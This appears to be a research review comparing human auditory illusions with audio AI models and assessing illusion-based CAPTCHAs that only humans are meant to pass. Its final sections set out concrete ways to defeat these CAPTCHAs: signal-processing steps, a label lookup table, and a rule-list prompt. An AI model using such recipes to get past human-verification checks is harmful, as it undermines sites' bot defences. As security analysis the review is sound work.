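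*Artificial Rigidities vs. Biological Noise* (Portillo López, 2026) used the classic combination of "ba" and "ga". AV-HuBERT classified 17 of 25 mismatched clips as "da" and the other eight as "ba". When the sound and video were both "ba", it classified 24 of 25 clips as "ba". Of 44 Spanish speakers who each watched one mismatched clip, 21 heard "da", 14 "ba", six "ga" and three "pa".

The share of "ba" answers was therefore 32.0% for the network and 31.8% for people. Such close agreement is mostly luck with samples this small, though Portillo López calls it a "striking quantitative isomorphism". The difference in fusion, 68% against 48%, could also be chance. He compared one network with 44 people who each answered once, so the variety in people's answers could reflect stable differences between them rather than the random variation in perception that he contrasts with the network's rigid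 answers.

### Models that follow the picture

Audio-visual language models, which answer questions about video with sound, tend to ignore the sound when it conflicts with the picture. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 500 videos, replacing the soundtrack in half of them with one from another video. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to describe what it saw and heard. Another language model scored the descriptions against captions written by people. Descriptions of the sound scored 60% on matching videos and 23% on mismatched ones.

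In one example, the video showed a helicopter over a city while the soundtrack contained a crying baby and a child speaking. The model described the helicopter's sound as "clear and distinct", though it also mentioned the child as background noise.

The information about the sound was still inside the model. Selvakumar and colleagues converted its intermediate representations of the audio into words, which captured the correct sounds with a score of 61.4%. They then blocked the model's last layers from using the video while it wrote its answer. Its descriptions of the sound became almost as good as when the video matched the sound, which is good evidence that the video had been suppressing the audio information.

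The likely cause is training that relied mostly on images. When the model described sounds, about 85% of the relevant words were among the top three choices of a related model that received only the video. The researchers found similar behaviour in other open models, but they mainly studied sounds other than speech. Their result therefore differs from the McGurk effect, in which people combine the sound with the picture.

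### Using these effects to separate people from machines

Clips like "Laurel" and "Yanny" would make a poor CAPTCHA because people hear different words in them. A verifier that accepted only "Laurel" would have rejected about three-quarters of the Swiss listeners, and one that accepted both words would also let through any bot that recognised either. A designer could filter the clip until nearly everyone heard "Laurel", but that version would probably be easier for a speech recogniser too.

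The McGurk effect would not make a much better CAPTCHA. If a site accepted only "da", humans in Portillo López's experiment would have passed 48% of the time and AV-HuBERT 68%. A recogniser that received only the sound would presumably answer "ba" and fail, but an adaptive attacker could identify the sound and the lip movement separately, then look up the usual fusion in a table.

A site could instead play a video with a mismatched soundtrack and ask what the user hears. Most people would presumably notice the sound of a crying baby over a video of a helicopter, while a model like Qwen2.5-Omni might not. A bot could easily get around this by sending the model only the sound.

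The mismatch is harder to avoid when a system needs both sound and images. Selvakumar and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should respond to an ambulance siren before the ambulance comes into view. A person nearby would hear the siren, but a model that relied too heavily on images could miss it.

The McGurk effect creates the opposite risk, because it misleads people without changing the audio. Guan and Valiant warn that someone who controlled a screen near a public announcement could change what viewers heard. A recogniser using only the audio would still receive the original words, so its transcript could be right even if many people present remembered something else.

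## Whether audio models fall for human auditory illusions

Unlike the McGurk effect, which needs video, many illusions need only sound. Kim and colleagues collected ten of these in the Auditory Illusion Benchmark and tested ten audio models on them. When an illusion came from the mechanics of hearing, most models' answers matched the physical signal rather than what people hear. Several models gave answers closer to what people hear when the illusion partly depended on knowledge of language or music. However, the published scores give little sign that the models' answers depended on the sounds.

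### Ten illusions in two groups

The benchmark contains 10,385 clips meant to produce an illusion and 4,444 matched control clips without one. Kim and colleagues sort the illusions into two types, following the psychologist Richard Gregory's division of visual illusions. Physics-based illusions come from the acoustics or the basic workings of the ear. In knowledge-based illusions, expectations about language, music or context also shape what people hear.

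| Illusion | What people tend to hear | Group | Clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing fundamental | A low note that the signal lacks | Physics | 1,080 |
| Tartini tone | A third tone when two others sound together | Physics | 720 |
| Zwicker tone | A faint tone after a noise has stopped | Physics | 432 |
| Speech-to-song | Singing, when a spoken phrase repeats | Knowledge | 2,304 |
| Temporal gap | An unbroken sound despite a short silence | Knowledge | 1,350 |
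| Shepard tone | A pitch that keeps rising or falling | Knowledge | 1,296 |
| Risset rhythm | A beat that keeps changing speed | Knowledge | 960 |
| Phonemic restoration | A speech sound that noise has replaced | Knowledge | 915 |
| Tempo change | A change of speed that did not happen | Knowledge | 896 |
| Continuity | A tone that carries on through noise | Knowledge | 432 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The temporal gap, for example, needs no knowledge, since both the ear's filters and a model's 25-millisecond frames can miss a very short silence. A model that missed it would still get credit for a human-like expectation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted the illusions by main cause and that the division isn't strict. But they published scores only for the two groups, so readers can't check whether moving an illusion from one group to the other would change the results.

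### Missing speech and continuous tones

Phonemic restoration, which let Warren's listeners hear the missing "s" in "legislatures", works when the noise is at least as loud as the surrounding speech. It starts to fail once the gap is about as long as a word. In the benchmark, listeners judge whether the speech is complete.

The continuity illusion is a similar repair of a simpler sound. When the noise between two short tones is loud enough to mask a tone, people hear one long tone running through it. MIT's *Bayesian Auditory Scene Analysis*, a page of playable demonstrations, includes a version made entirely of noise. When a quiet noise suddenly gets louder, people tend to hear it continuing under a second, louder noise, but if it gets louder gradually, they usually hear a single noise.

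### Speech that turns into song

The psychologist Diana Deutsch put a looped phrase, "but they sometimes behave so strangely", on a CD of audio demonstrations. After a few repetitions the phrase seems to be sung, although the recording never changes. Deutsch, Lapidis and Henthorn (2008) presented the first formal study of the effect. In UC San Diego's *Speech-to-Song Illusion*, listeners rated the phrase as song after ten exact repetitions, but still rated it as speech if the repetitions between the first and last had shifted slightly in pitch or had their syllables reordered.

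How readily speech turns into song also depends on the phrase. The University of Kent's *speech to song illusion* compares two versions of "Ducks can fly", and for most people the one with a flatter pitch is likely to turn into song sooner. Rathcke and Smit (2025), in *Musical aptitude moderates ease and vividness but not frequency*, took phrases that had rarely turned into song and either flattened their pitch or lengthened the more resonant part of each syllable. Both changes made the phrases turn into song more often, about half the time.

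### A tone after the noise has stopped

To produce a Zwicker tone, a designer removes one band of frequencies from broadband noise, plays the noise for a few seconds and stops it. *Stochastic resonance controlled upregulation of internal noise after hearing loss* (2016) describes the result as a faint, almost pure tone that lasts 1 to 6 seconds. Its pitch lies inside the missing band.

The same paper proposes that the auditory system amplifies its internal noise in the frequency channels that received no input, and that people briefly hear this noise. While the illusory tone lasts, listeners can detect real tones at nearby frequencies that are up to 13 dB fainter than usual. That fits the proposal, but the cause remains unsettled.

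Barker, Hoare and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 studies in *The Zwicker tone as a model to investigate auditory processing and tinnitus* and found that about half of people hear the tone. The share ranged from 30% to 100% between studies, partly because they used different noises. In one study of ten people, nobody heard a tone when the missing band was centred on 125 Hz, but everybody did at 1,000 and 2,000 Hz. In another, 10 of 11 people with tinnitus heard it, compared with 14 of 33 without.

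### How the benchmark scores an answer

Each clip comes with a multiple-choice question that has two or three options. Kim and colleagues calculate two scores from a model's answers to the illusion clips. Human-likeness accuracy, H, is the share that match the human-reference answer. Reality alignment, R, is the share that match the physical ground truth. The illusion susceptibility index is the difference:

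index = H − R

The index is 1 for a model that always gives the illusory answer and −1 for one that always gives the physically correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the illusory answer to 26.1% of the physics-based clips and the physically correct answer to 73.9%, so its index is 0.261 − 0.739 = −0.478. On the knowledge-based clips, its index is 0.707 − 0.322 = 0.385. Those two shares add up to 1.029, but the total should not exceed 1 if no answer can count as both illusory and physically correct. Kim and colleagues don't explain this, though an error of that size would not change the overall pattern.

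The average index can also mislead, because it weights every clip equally and 79% of the clips are knowledge-based. With this weighting, Gemini's average is 0.200, on the human side. If the two groups counted equally, it would be about −0.05.

### The human reference

The human answers came from 20 people with absolute pitch, the rare ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. Kim and colleagues chose them because some questions require reliable judgements of individual notes. They took the majority answer for each clip and kept only the illusion clips that produced the intended effect, so their human reference has an index of exactly 1.

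An ordinary person would score much lower than the human reference. In the pilot test by Bao and colleagues, 55% of people gave the illusory answer on the missing fundamental, which would be an index of about 0.10. Someone who never hears Zwicker tones and answers honestly would get −1 on those clips. Kim and colleagues write that the best model's average is less than half the human reference, but that reference is a panel's verdict on clips selected because the illusion worked. A randomly chosen listener might not be so far ahead of the model.

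Absolute pitch may also make the panel unusual. Rathcke and Smit tested 86 people and found that those who were better at noticing mistuned melodies experienced the change from speech to song more vividly, but not more often. Absolute pitch may therefore have little effect on a simple choice between speech and song.

It is also unclear how many people judged each clip. Even at five seconds per clip, one person would need over 20 hours to hear the full set. Perhaps each person heard only part of it, or the panel heard the smaller, 1,566-clip version that Kim and colleagues also provide.

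### What the models answered

| Source of the answers | Physics: index | Physics: controls right | Knowledge: index | Knowledge: controls right | Average index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | 1.000 | 11.0% | 0.744 | 60.7% | 0.799 |
| Random guessing | 0.000 | 50.0% | 0.000 | 45.0% | 0.000 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.271 | 40.4% | 0.505 | 59.2% | 0.455 |
| MuLLaMa | 0.319 | 36.8% | 0.207 | 43.2% | 0.231 |
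| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.478 | 73.7% | 0.385 | 53.5% | 0.200 |
| Kimi-Audio-Instruct | −0.752 | 78.2% | 0.262 | 62.1% | 0.044 |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct | −0.541 | 72.7% | −0.230 | 64.2% | −0.297 |
| Qwen2-Audio-Instruct, reworded prompt | −1.000 | 100.0% | −0.876 | 38.3% | −0.896 |

On physics-based illusions, only Audio Flamingo 3 and MuLLaMa leaned towards the human answer. The other eight models had negative scores, although two were too close to zero to show a real preference. On knowledge-based illusions, six of the ten models leaned towards the human answer.

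Gemini's and Kimi-Audio's preferences clearly reversed between the two groups. Fun-Audio-Chat's score went from −0.668 to 0.039, and the second score is closer to no preference than to a human profile. Kim and colleagues suggest that these models have learned expectations about language and music but don't share the low-level processing of the human ear. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since models with 7 to 9 billion parameters had both the highest and the lowest average scores.

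### Scores without listening

A program that ignores the sound and always gives the most common answer gets an average index of 0.799, well above the best model's 0.455. Kim and colleagues report this and warn that the index means little without the controls, where a model that really hears the illusion should give a different answer.

A program that ignores the audio gets only 11% of the controls right on the physics-based illusions, so the controls reveal it there. They are much less effective on the knowledge-based illusions, where the program gets 60.7% of controls right and has an index of 0.744. Both figures are higher than those of Audio Flamingo 3, which has the highest knowledge-based index of any model. The best evidence for human-like answers is therefore no better than what a program could achieve without using the audio.

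The physics-based controls have the opposite weakness. The illusory answer is right for only 11% of them, and the questions appear to have two options, so the literal answer must be right for the other 89%. Suppose that a model ignores the sound and simply prefers one answer, choosing the illusory one with frequency H and the literal one with frequency R. Its expected share of correct controls is

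C = 0.11 × H + 0.89 × R

The formula gives 69% for Gemini, where the real figure was 74%, and 79% for Kimi-Audio, where it was 78%. It comes within about 6 percentage points of the real figure for all ten models. Kim and colleagues observe that the most literal models also did best on the controls, and conclude that these models detect what is physically present. But a simple preference for answering "no" would produce almost the same pattern.

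This doesn't prove that the models ignored the sounds. The calculation assumes that a model has the same preference for all three illusions, and some models may have detected part of the difference. But a perfect measuring instrument would get 100% of these controls right and a program that always gave the literal answer would get 89%, so the test barely distinguishes the two. Adding more controls for which the illusory answer is correct would fix this. For the Zwicker tone, such a control could be a noise followed by a real faint tone.

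### Can these models judge pitch at all?

Some of the models fail at much easier listening tasks. *SonicBench* uses differences in sound that people can easily hear, and its three human participants got 91% right. The best model, Qwen3-Omni, got 72%, and about half of the 36 systems scored close to chance. Audio Flamingo 3 got 48% on pitch, 50% on loudness and 47% on duration, where guessing would give 50%. A model that can't tell a high note from a low one seems unlikely to hear an illusory change of pitch.

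An audio model may contain the information it needs without using it in its answer. The same researchers took the encoders of eight models and trained a small classifier on the output of each. The classifiers averaged at least 60% accuracy, while most of the complete models stayed near 50%. Pitch, loudness and duration were among the easier properties to recover, sometimes with close to 90% accuracy. The models therefore seem to lose much of the information they need after the encoder.

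Asking the models for more reasoning rarely helped. MiMo-Audio, for example, wrote out a procedure to "listen and measure" a clip, but its estimate of 2.5 seconds was wrong. It then reasoned correctly from that estimate that the clip was longer than the 2.4-second limit.

### Preferences that look like human hearing

In *Hearing Like Humans?*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of false resemblance when they tested the bouba/kiki effect, in which most people match the made-up word "bouba" to a rounded shape and "kiki" to a pointed one. They played recordings of the two words to eight models and asked whether each sounded rounded or pointed. MiniCPM-o 4.5 called "bouba" rounded 90% of the time, as most people would, but it also called "kiki" rounded 84% of the time. Qwen3-Omni chose "rounded" in 89% of trials when that option came first and in 45% when it came second.

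Tsai and colleagues could detect the second problem because they presented each option first in half of the trials. Kim and colleagues don't report doing this, so the order of the options may have influenced their results too.

Even a perfect score can be misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash matched "bouba" and "kiki" to the expected shapes every time, whereas people did so 81% of the time for "bouba" and 62% for "kiki". But its ratings of 536 less familiar made-up words had a correlation of only 0.39 with people's. The highest possible correlation was about 0.84, given how much people differ among themselves. Tsai and colleagues think the model probably recognised the two famous words and knew which shapes belong to them.

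Famous illusions carry a similar risk. A model could detect that a spoken phrase is repeating and base its answer on training text that describes how people hear this as song. Kim and colleagues generated new clips, which prevents a model from memorising particular recordings but not from recognising the set-up.

### A different prompt, a different result

Kim and colleagues gave three models the same clips with reworded questions. Qwen2-Audio's average index fell from −0.297 to −0.896, a larger change than most of the differences between models. Rewording affected the other two models less. The average for Pengi, a small model whose replies often fitted none of the options, rose from 0.076 to 0.192, and Qwen-Audio-Chat's hardly changed.

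With the new wording, Qwen2-Audio gave the literal answer to every physics-based illusion and got every physics-based control right, but its score on the knowledge-based controls fell from 64% to 38%, below the 45% expected from guessing. The new wording may have made the model more likely to choose one answer, or changed which answer counted as correct. Excellent hearing seems a less likely explanation, because it is hard to see why clearer questions would make the model perfect on simple tones and worse on everything else.

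### What would count as perceiving an illusion

These results show which answers the models tend to choose under particular prompts. They don't show that any model perceived an illusion, or that the literal models measured the sound accurately. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the two groups to learned expectations about language and music. This explanation is plausible, but hard to separate from a tendency to choose different answers to different questions.

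A more convincing test would change one feature of a sound and check whether the model's answer changes as a person's would, because a model that merely preferred one answer would fail. In the continuity illusion, the model should stop reporting a continuous tone when the noise becomes too weak to hide the tone. In speech-to-song, it should report song when a phrase repeats exactly, but not when the syllables are jumbled. The pitch it reports for a Zwicker tone should move when the missing frequency band moves.

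Software can pass at least one test of this kind. The program behind the MIT demonstrations looks for the most probable combination of sound sources behind a recording. It always finds two sources when the quiet noise suddenly gets louder and one when the level rises gradually, as people usually do. It also strongly favors a single long tone when loud noise covers the middle. The program is not an audio-language model, but its illusions result from how it analyses sound, so a bias toward one answer can't explain them.

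### The auditory Turing test

*Moravec's Paradox* (Noever and McKee, 2025) compared people and machines on a broader set of difficult sounds, including overlapping voices, heavy noise, echoes and a few illusions. The best model, an audio version of GPT-4o, got 9 of 131 clips right, or 6.9%. Nine volunteers averaged 52%, with scores from 30% to 83%.

The gap is large, but the details are confusing. Noever and McKee describe the test as having 917 challenges, which is 131 clips multiplied by seven models. The volunteers apparently heard only 23 clips, and the paper doesn't give the models' scores on those same clips. The paper also calls human performance "near-perfect" in one passage, although the human score was 52%.

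Two of the seven models got nothing right. The results also list 262 "tests with errors", exactly twice the number of clips (131), so both models may have failed on every clip for technical reasons. That would not affect the 6.9%, but it would make the overall machine average of 2.6% meaningless.

The illusion part was not a fair comparison either. Volunteers who were given a cue word beforehand heard that word in an ambiguous clip. The model apparently received no cue, so we can't tell from its answer whether one would have changed its interpretation.

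The models were also weak by current standards. Apart from GPT-4o, only versions of Whisper got anything right, including the very small "tiny" one. *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 audio-language models on 32 kinds of listening task and gave a sample of 640 questions to 24 people. Six models beat the people overall. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did particularly well on memory and reasoning.

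People still outscored every model on auditory processing, the tasks closest to plain hearing, where the best model, Gemini, scored 62%. The best models scored up to 95% on tasks where knowledge of words helps, such as understanding distorted sound. No model scored above 46% on locating a sound in space. Jin and colleagues used different clips than Noever and McKee did, so these figures don't directly replace the 6.9%, but that number is clearly a poor guide to how well 2026 models cope with distorted speech.

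## CAPTCHAs that accept the illusion as the right answer

Kim and colleagues found that most audio models follow the physical signal on simple acoustic illusions. A website could use this to block bots by playing an illusion and accepting only the answer that people give. Bao and colleagues call this reverse-capability verification and have built two CAPTCHAs that use it, HIPI and YINGCHEN. People passed both tests together 76% of the time, while the best machine attack succeeded 3% of the time. The human result is fairly solid, but the machine result is much weaker evidence that the tests stop bots, because the models did about as well as an informed guesser and a short program could probably pass both tests almost every time.

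For a sound x, let t(x) be the physical ground truth and h(x) the human-reference answer. The verifier treats a submitted answer y as follows:

accept(x, y) = 1 if y = h(x), and 0 otherwise

In an ordinary audio CAPTCHA, the digits people hear, h(x), are the digits in the recording, t(x), so the test works only if people are better than machines at finding t(x). A reverse-capability CAPTCHA uses only sounds for which h(x) and t(x) differ. The correct answer is h(x), so a machine fails if it answers t(x) or anything else. Bao and colleagues argue that progress in AI could make such a test stronger, since better models should measure sounds more accurately.

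That argument assumes the bot will report what is actually in the audio, but its owner only wants the answer the CAPTCHA accepts. A machine can learn to predict what people hear, and a more capable model may also be better at this.

### Sounds for labelling

HIPI uses three kinds of sound, each in a rising and a falling version. The best known is the Shepard–Risset glissando, a tone that seems to rise or fall forever. The psychologist Roger Shepard published a version with separate steps in 1964, and the composer Jean-Claude Risset later made it continuous.

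Frane (2024), in *Revitalizing Classic Illusions*, gives a recipe. Software first generates a single pure tone that sweeps upwards through ten octaves, from 19.6 Hz to 20,070 Hz, doubling in frequency with each octave. It cuts the sweep into ten pieces of one octave each and plays them all at once. The result is ten tones, always an octave apart and all rising together:

f_k(t) = 19.6 × 2^(k + t/T), for k = 0 to 9

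Here f_k is the frequency of tone k in Hz, and T is the time a tone takes to rise one octave. After T seconds, each tone has reached the frequency at which the one above it started, so the software can loop the piece without an audible join. The highest tone drops out and a new one enters at the bottom. To hide this, the software makes the tones in the middle of the range loud and fades them towards both ends along a bell-shaped curve. Listeners follow the rising tones and don't notice the replacements.

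Bao and colleagues use the same ten-octave range, with the loudest part between 200 and 250 Hz, and play the glissando for 7 seconds. They count "no clear trend" as the physical ground truth, because the sound ends up where it began. The human-reference answer is "rising" or "falling".

This choice of ground truth is questionable. Frane notes that pitch is a subjective experience, so there is no true pitch for a listener to get wrong. A program would have to measure something else. It could measure how the energy is spread over frequency, which shows no lasting change because the bell-shaped curve does not move. It could also track the individual tones in a spectrogram, all of which rise. Tracking the tones is just as accurate, and it leads to the answer that the verifier accepts.

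The second kind of sound is a high tone that changes very slightly. It starts between 3,000 and 5,000 Hz and moves by 20 to 28 cents in 7 seconds, where a cent is a hundredth of a semitone. A tone that starts at 4,000 Hz and rises by 24 cents ends at

4,000 × 2^(24/1200) ≈ 4,056 Hz

Many listeners can't tell whether such a tone is rising or falling, particularly above 4,000 Hz. The human-reference answer is "no clear trend", while the physical ground truth is "rising" or "falling".

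The third kind is a hiss from 120 to 8,000 Hz in which one band is 16 to 20 dB stronger than the rest. This band is about two-thirds of an octave wide and either rises from about 550 Hz to about 2,600 Hz or falls over the same range. It appears in a spectrogram as a sloping ridge. People mostly just hear noise, and "noise" is the accepted answer.

The spoken instruction tells users to type R if a sound rises, F if it falls, L if it has "no clear overall trend" and N if it is noise. One of the three kinds of sound really is noise, and a change of a quarter of a semitone in 7 seconds is arguably not a clear trend, so a machine that measured all three perfectly could still reasonably give the accepted label for each.

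### Sounds for counting

YINGCHEN asks listeners to count the sounds, so its physical ground truth is less open to dispute. It uses three sounds that people tend to miss, wholly or partly, and adds clearly audible bursts of noise.

The first is a tone at 23 to 24 Hz. People can hear such low frequencies only at high levels, and many small loudspeakers barely reproduce them. The second is a one-second burst of noise 65 to 68 dB quieter than the clear bursts, or about 2,000 times lower in pressure. Listeners usually don't count either sound.

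The third is a one-second burst of noise interrupted by 0.1 to 2.5 milliseconds of silence. Physically it is two sounds, but people count one. Listeners in *80 Hz auditory steady state responses (ASSR) elicited by silent gaps* needed a gap slightly longer than 2.5 milliseconds on average, and they heard broadband noise, where gaps are easier to notice. The CAPTCHA's noise covers only a narrow band around 500 or 750 Hz. In *Optimization of the Operant Silent Gap-in-Noise Detection Paradigm in Humans*, the shortest gap people could detect in narrow-band noise got longer as the frequency went down, and people without tinnitus already needed about 6 milliseconds at 2,000 Hz.

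### Choosing the sounds

Bao and colleagues started with 13 classes of sound, counting rising and falling versions separately, and made 20 examples of each. They recruited 20 native English speakers online, who had to confirm that they were wearing headphones or earphones in a quiet place. Each person heard one example of every class. A class passed if at least 16 of the 20 answers (80%) matched the researchers' prediction.

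| Sound | Physical ground truth | Accepted answer | Listeners who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shepard–Risset glissando, rising | No clear trend | Rising | 100% |
| Shepard–Risset glissando, falling | No clear trend | Falling | 100% |
| Small high glide, rising | Rising | No clear trend | 85% |
| Small high glide, falling | Falling | No clear trend | 80% |
| Moving ridge in noise, rising | Rising | Noise | 80% |
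| Moving ridge in noise, falling | Falling | Noise | 80% |
| Very low tone | One sound | None | 90% |
| Very quiet noise | One sound | None | 95% |
| Noise with a tiny gap | Two sounds | One | 90% |

Two well-known illusions failed, including the missing fundamental, which reached only 55%. People differ in whether they hear the missing note, and *Harmonic vowels and neural dynamics* reports that musical expertise alone doesn't predict who will. It would therefore be hard to predict which answer a given user should give.

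The Zwicker tone did much worse, with three of the 20 people (15%) reporting a faint tone after the noise stopped. This is below the lowest figure in the review by Barker, Hoare and colleagues. The missing band lay between 3,000 and 4,000 Hz, higher than in the experiment where all ten listeners heard the tone. People listening at home may also have had too much background noise.

The other two classes consisted of two Shepard tones half an octave apart, joined by a rising or falling glide. Without the glide, people disagree about which tone is higher, because the distance around the octave is the same in both directions. Frane had already found that the glide determines which tone sounds higher for about 91% of 91 students. Both classes passed the pilot easily, with 100% and 95% of participants giving the expected answer, but Bao and colleagues dropped them because the question has only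 three possible answers and doesn't fit with the others.

With 20 listeners, an 80% threshold is not very strict, because a class for which only 70% of people give the expected answer would still pass about a quarter of the time. Three of the nine chosen classes scored exactly 80%, and the true figure for any of them could be from 58% to 92%.

### One challenge of each kind

HIPI stands for "Human Instinct Pigeonholes It". The software picks four sounds at random from the six classes, with repeats allowed, and joins them into one recording with short silences in between. The user types four letters and fails if any of them is wrong. If the recording contains a falling glissando, a small rising glide, noise with a rising ridge and a rising glissando, the accepted answer is FLNR. The designers' physical labels would give LRRL, which is wrong in all four places.

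YINGCHEN stands for "Your Inner Number Gremlin Counts Heard Events Naturally". It plays ten sounds separated by 200 to 300 milliseconds of silence, and the user types a single number. The software first picks the accepted answer, from 2 to 8, and then chooses sounds to fit it. For an answer of 5, it might use three clear noises, two noises with a tiny gap, three very low tones and two very quiet noises:

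accepted answer = clear noises + noises with a gap = 3 + 2 = 5

physical count = 10 + noises with a gap = 10 + 2 = 12

The accepted answer can never match the physical count. All ten sounds are really there, so the physical count is at least 10, while the accepted answer is at most 8.

### Seven models and 50 people

Bao and colleagues tested the seven audio-language models from their retest of older CAPTCHAs on 100 challenges of each kind, using the same eight strategies. In the simplest, the model received only the recording, which included the spoken instruction. In four others, they added the instruction as text, asked the model to check its work, described how the sounds were made, or told it to answer as an untrained listener would. In the last three, they gave one solved example, took the most common of seven answers from the same model, or took the most common answer across all seven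 models.

| Solver | HIPI | YINGCHEN | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 19% | 12% | 3% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash | 8% | 16% | 1% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 3% | 16% | 0% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 2% | 17% | 1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 1% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen2-Audio-7B | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| People | 78% | 90% | 76% |

The table gives each model's best result with any strategy. Providing a solved example worked best, and produced both the 19% and the 17%. Voting across models was one of the weakest strategies, because the models that were wrong outvoted the ones that were right. On nine older CAPTCHAs, the best attacks passed between 45% and 100% of the time.

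The human figures come from the same 50 people who tried the older designs. The true pass rate is likely between 65% and 87% for HIPI and between 79% and 96% for YINGCHEN. HIPI typically took 51 seconds, including 28 seconds to play its four sounds, and YINGCHEN took 29 seconds. YINGCHEN was replayed by 12% of people, the lowest share for any CAPTCHA in the study. Participants rated YINGCHEN 3.1 out of 5 and HIPI 2.7.

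People passed two older designs more often than either new one. One used spoken characters with pauses between them, which people rated 4.1, and the other asked about categories of sound. Machines can now solve both older designs, so a site that switched to the new tests would be giving its users more trouble in return for security. Whether the new tests would provide that security depends on what the low machine scores mean.

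### What a guesser would score

The YINGCHEN answer is one of only seven numbers. If they are equally likely, a bot that always answers 5 passes

1/7 ≈ 14%

of the time without receiving any sound at all. Kimi-Audio's 17% was the best of 50 attacks, and a guesser would do that well on 100 challenges about a quarter of the time. Only five of the 50 attacks scored above 14%. There is no good evidence that any model could solve the task, but the test also can't push a sensible bot below about 14%, which means roughly seven attempts per success. Making the sequence longer would widen the range of answers, at the cost of giving people more to count.

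HIPI is much harder to guess blindly. Its four letters allow 256 answers, and guessing one of the most common is right about 1% of the time. But a solver can do better with very little knowledge, because two-thirds of the sounds have L or N as the accepted label.

| What the solver can do | Sounds labelled correctly | HIPI pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Picks letters at random | 25% | 0.4% |
| Uses only L and N | 33% | 1.2% |
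| Recognises noise and calls every tone L | 67% | 20% |
| Also recognises the glissando, but guesses its direction | 83% | 48% |
| Also follows the direction of the glissando | 100% | 100% |

Each pass rate is the share of correct labels raised to the fourth power. A solver that could only tell a hiss from a tone would therefore pass about (2/3)^4 ≈ 20% of the time, close to the highest machine score in the study, 19%. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus may have worked differently, but its score requires no more ability than that. If the same solver guessed on YINGCHEN, it would pass both tests 0.20 × 0.14 ≈ 2.8% of the time, close to the reported maximum of 3%.

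Some of the very low scores may reflect the format of the replies rather than what the models heard. The verifier rejects any reply that contains an explanation or a number written as a word. GPT-Audio-1.5 passed none of the YINGCHEN challenges with a plain request and 16% after seeing a solved example. The example may have taught it the answer format, but an attacker could fix formatting errors with a line of code.

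### Whether the models tend towards the truth

The case for reverse-capability verification depends on models failing because they identify the physical sounds correctly. Bao and colleagues tested this by examining the challenges that the models failed and, for HIPI, calculating the share of individual labels that matched the physical ground truth. They report that this share was between about 11% and 44% for five of the seven models with every strategy, and conclude that the models "exhibit a tendency to recover physical stimulus labels".

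A solver that picks among the four letters at random will match the physical label 25% of the time. One that always answers R will match 33% of the time, because the physical labels are split equally among R, F and L and are never N. Of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, ten scored above 25%, and five of those, all using Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, scored above 33%.

Flash's best score, 44% on 400 sounds, is unlikely to be luck, so the model probably recovered some of the directions. Most of the other models matched the physical labels less often than random letters would. Invalid replies, which count as mismatches, explain some of this, as do replies of N for noise, which is the human answer. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which is closely related to Flash, never matched more than 18% of the physical labels but had the highest pass rate.

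The physical count in YINGCHEN is always higher than the accepted one, so Bao and colleagues measured how often wrong answers were too high. A solver that guesses from 2 to 8 will be too high in half of its errors. They describe a pronounced tendency to overcount, but leaving aside the strategy with a solved example, only three of the 42 combinations exceeded 50%, all from Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. Several models gave no valid answers, or gave valid answers that were nearly always too low.

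The solved example raised the share to 100% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus and to between 80% and 90% for three other models. The accepted answer in that example was 8, the highest possible. A model that repeated the 8 would be right about 14% of the time and too high in every other case, so its errors would look exactly like a strong tendency towards the physical truth. An example with the answer 2 would distinguish copying from that tendency, because a model that copied the 2 would never be too high.

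An accurate count would always be 10 or more, but a model can exceed the accepted answer without detecting any hidden sounds. Reporting how often the models gave the exact physical count would have been more informative.

This is unsurprising given *SonicBench*, where many models were close to chance on pitch and loudness even when the differences were obvious to people. General-purpose models are more likely to be confused than correct about changes in pitch that many people can't hear and sounds 65 dB below their neighbours. They fail the CAPTCHAs either way. But if confusion is the main reason, the tests are conventional ones, easy for people and hard for machines, and better models could weaken their security instead of strengthening it.

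### Solvers that know the sounds

Each class of sound has one fixed accepted answer, so a solver only has to identify the class and look up the answer in a table with nine rows. It doesn't have to hear as people do, and it needs no information about how people hear.

Bao and colleagues exclude trained solvers from their threat model and leave them to future work. This omission matters more here than in most CAPTCHA studies because the paper lists the settings for every sound. An attacker could use these settings to generate a million labelled examples in an afternoon without human listeners, since each sound's class determines its label.

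Training may not even be necessary. YINGCHEN would probably fall to four steps of ordinary signal processing:

1. Remove everything below 100 Hz, which deletes the very low tones.
2. Ignore anything more than 40 dB quieter than the loudest sound, which deletes the very quiet noises.
3. Join any two sounds less than 100 milliseconds apart, which closes the tiny gaps but leaves the silences of 200 to 300 milliseconds.
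4. Count what remains after the spoken instruction.

The result is the number of clear noises plus the number of noises with a gap, which is the accepted answer. Editing software uses much the same steps to find pauses in a recording. The program would reach the same answer as a person because it discards the details that the ear also misses.

HIPI would take slightly more work. A program could first check whether the energy is spread over a broad band, in which case the answer is N, or concentrated in narrow lines. If the lowest strong line is above 2,500 Hz, the sound is the small glide and the answer is L. Otherwise it is a glissando, and the answer is R if the lines rise or F if they fall. Direction matters only for the glissando, where people hear the same direction that the program measures.

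Nobody seems to have published a test of either program, and real recordings might cause some trouble. Both programs would probably still work, because the classes are so far apart. For example, the silences between the YINGCHEN sounds are at least 80 times as long as the longest gap within a sound.

Even among prompts, the study left out an obvious attack. One prompt explained the mechanism and described the kinds of sound, but didn't include the answer the site accepts for each. Another, about imitating an untrained listener, didn't describe the sounds. An attacker who knew the design would put the sounds and their accepted answers into one prompt, as a list of rules such as "if it is a hiss, answer N", and could add a dozen solved examples instead of one.

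*SonicBench* suggests that the encoders of existing models are a good starting point for training a solver. Small classifiers recovered properties such as pitch from these encoders after learning from only about 50 questions each. They did worse on some other properties, including counting, so an encoder might not be enough for YINGCHEN, though the four-step program doesn't need an encoder.

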